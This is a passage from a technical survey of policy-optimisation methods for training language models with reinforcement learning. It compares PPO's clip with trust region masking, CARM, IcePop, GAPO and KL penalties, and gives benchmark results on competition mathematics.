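Some methods keep the clip and also remove responses on which the two policies differ too much. Li and colleagues' trust region masking discards an entire response if the KL divergence between the policies exceeds a threshold at any token. They argue that removing only that token would not help theoretically, because the policies would still differ just as much.

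Li and colleagues explain that discarding responses doesn't restore the guarantee either. Their main theorem requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the model could reach, and if it does, the mask discards nothing. Their experiments also used a threshold of 0.05, which is 500 times the divergence in their numerical example. In practice, the mask does remove some very harmful gradients, and engineers can treat a high rejection rate as a sign of a mismatch.

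In their test on an 8B model, both the maximum-based mask and one based on the average divergence kept training stable. PPO's clip widened the gap between the programs and lowered the AIME 2025 score, compared with weighting tokens by their ratios without a clip. This conflicts with Qi and colleagues' finding that the unclipped version collapses. The two groups used different models and problems, so either result may depend on the setting.

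The maximum-based mask also rejects longer responses more often. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, the mask rejects about 5% of 500-token responses and 55% of 8,000-token ones. Averaging over the response avoids this, but a simple average of log-ratios can hide large changes. For example, the logarithms of the ratios 10 and 0.1 cancel, so the average shows no change.

*CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by averaging the absolute values of the log-ratios. Its comparison of several filters with the clip alone is one of the few direct tests of adding a second limit to the clip. The scores are average accuracies on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

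| Limit | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Clip alone | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Clip and IcePop, a token-level filter | 36.9 | 57.9 |
| Clip and trust region masking | 54.8 | 66.9 |
| Clip and average log-ratio | 61.6 | 67.3 |
| Clip and CARM | 63.5 | 70.4 |

CARM added nearly 20 points for the smaller model and 6 for the larger one, but on robot tasks, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that adding a KL term to the clip rarely helped. The results probably differ because part of the gap between policies now comes from the software, and the clip cannot remove that part.

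A KL penalty would not necessarily bring the same gain, because a filter changes which responses the model learns from and doesn't pull on the policy. Results also depend heavily on the choice of filter. IcePop did worse than the clip alone on mathematics but averaged 65.4 on programming problems, against 58.4 for the clip. Filtering can also waste data. CARM would have kept only 161 of the 1,024 responses in one batch from the 4B model.

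### Successful training with the clip

The failures above did not occur in every run. With the clip alone, the 9B model in the table still averaged 64%. DAPO's 32B model also trained with a clip and no KL penalty of either kind. Its clip had a higher upper limit, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further, so its success is better evidence for a modified clip than for the original symmetric one.

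Jia and colleagues adjust the clip further. Their method, GAPO, widens the upper limit for correct answers to problems that the model rarely solves. If c of k responses to a prompt are correct, the upper limit for a correct response is

ε_high = ε_low + (ε_max − ε_low) · (k − c)/(k − 1)

With eight responses and limits of 0.2 and 0.28, the upper limit for a correct answer is 0.28 if it is the only one and 0.21 if there are seven. GAPO takes this rule from the KL-penalised problem, in which the best ratio increases with the advantage, but does not add a penalty to the objective.

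GAPO's gain over a fixed clip is small compared with the gain from training at all. A 1.5B reasoning model scored 28.5% on AIME 2024 before training, 41.3% after training with a fixed clip on whole-response ratios, and 44.0% with GAPO. These figures come from one run per method. On a second model, Jia and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds and found a significant gain on AIME 2024 but a loss on AMC, an easier competition.

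Developers of other large models have added a second limit or used a different one. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps the clip and also discards responses with negative advantages when their average log-ratio indicates that the policy has drifted too far. Yao and colleagues report that Kimi k1.5 and k2.5 use a penalty on the squared log-ratio, which pulls the policy back toward the one that generated the responses.
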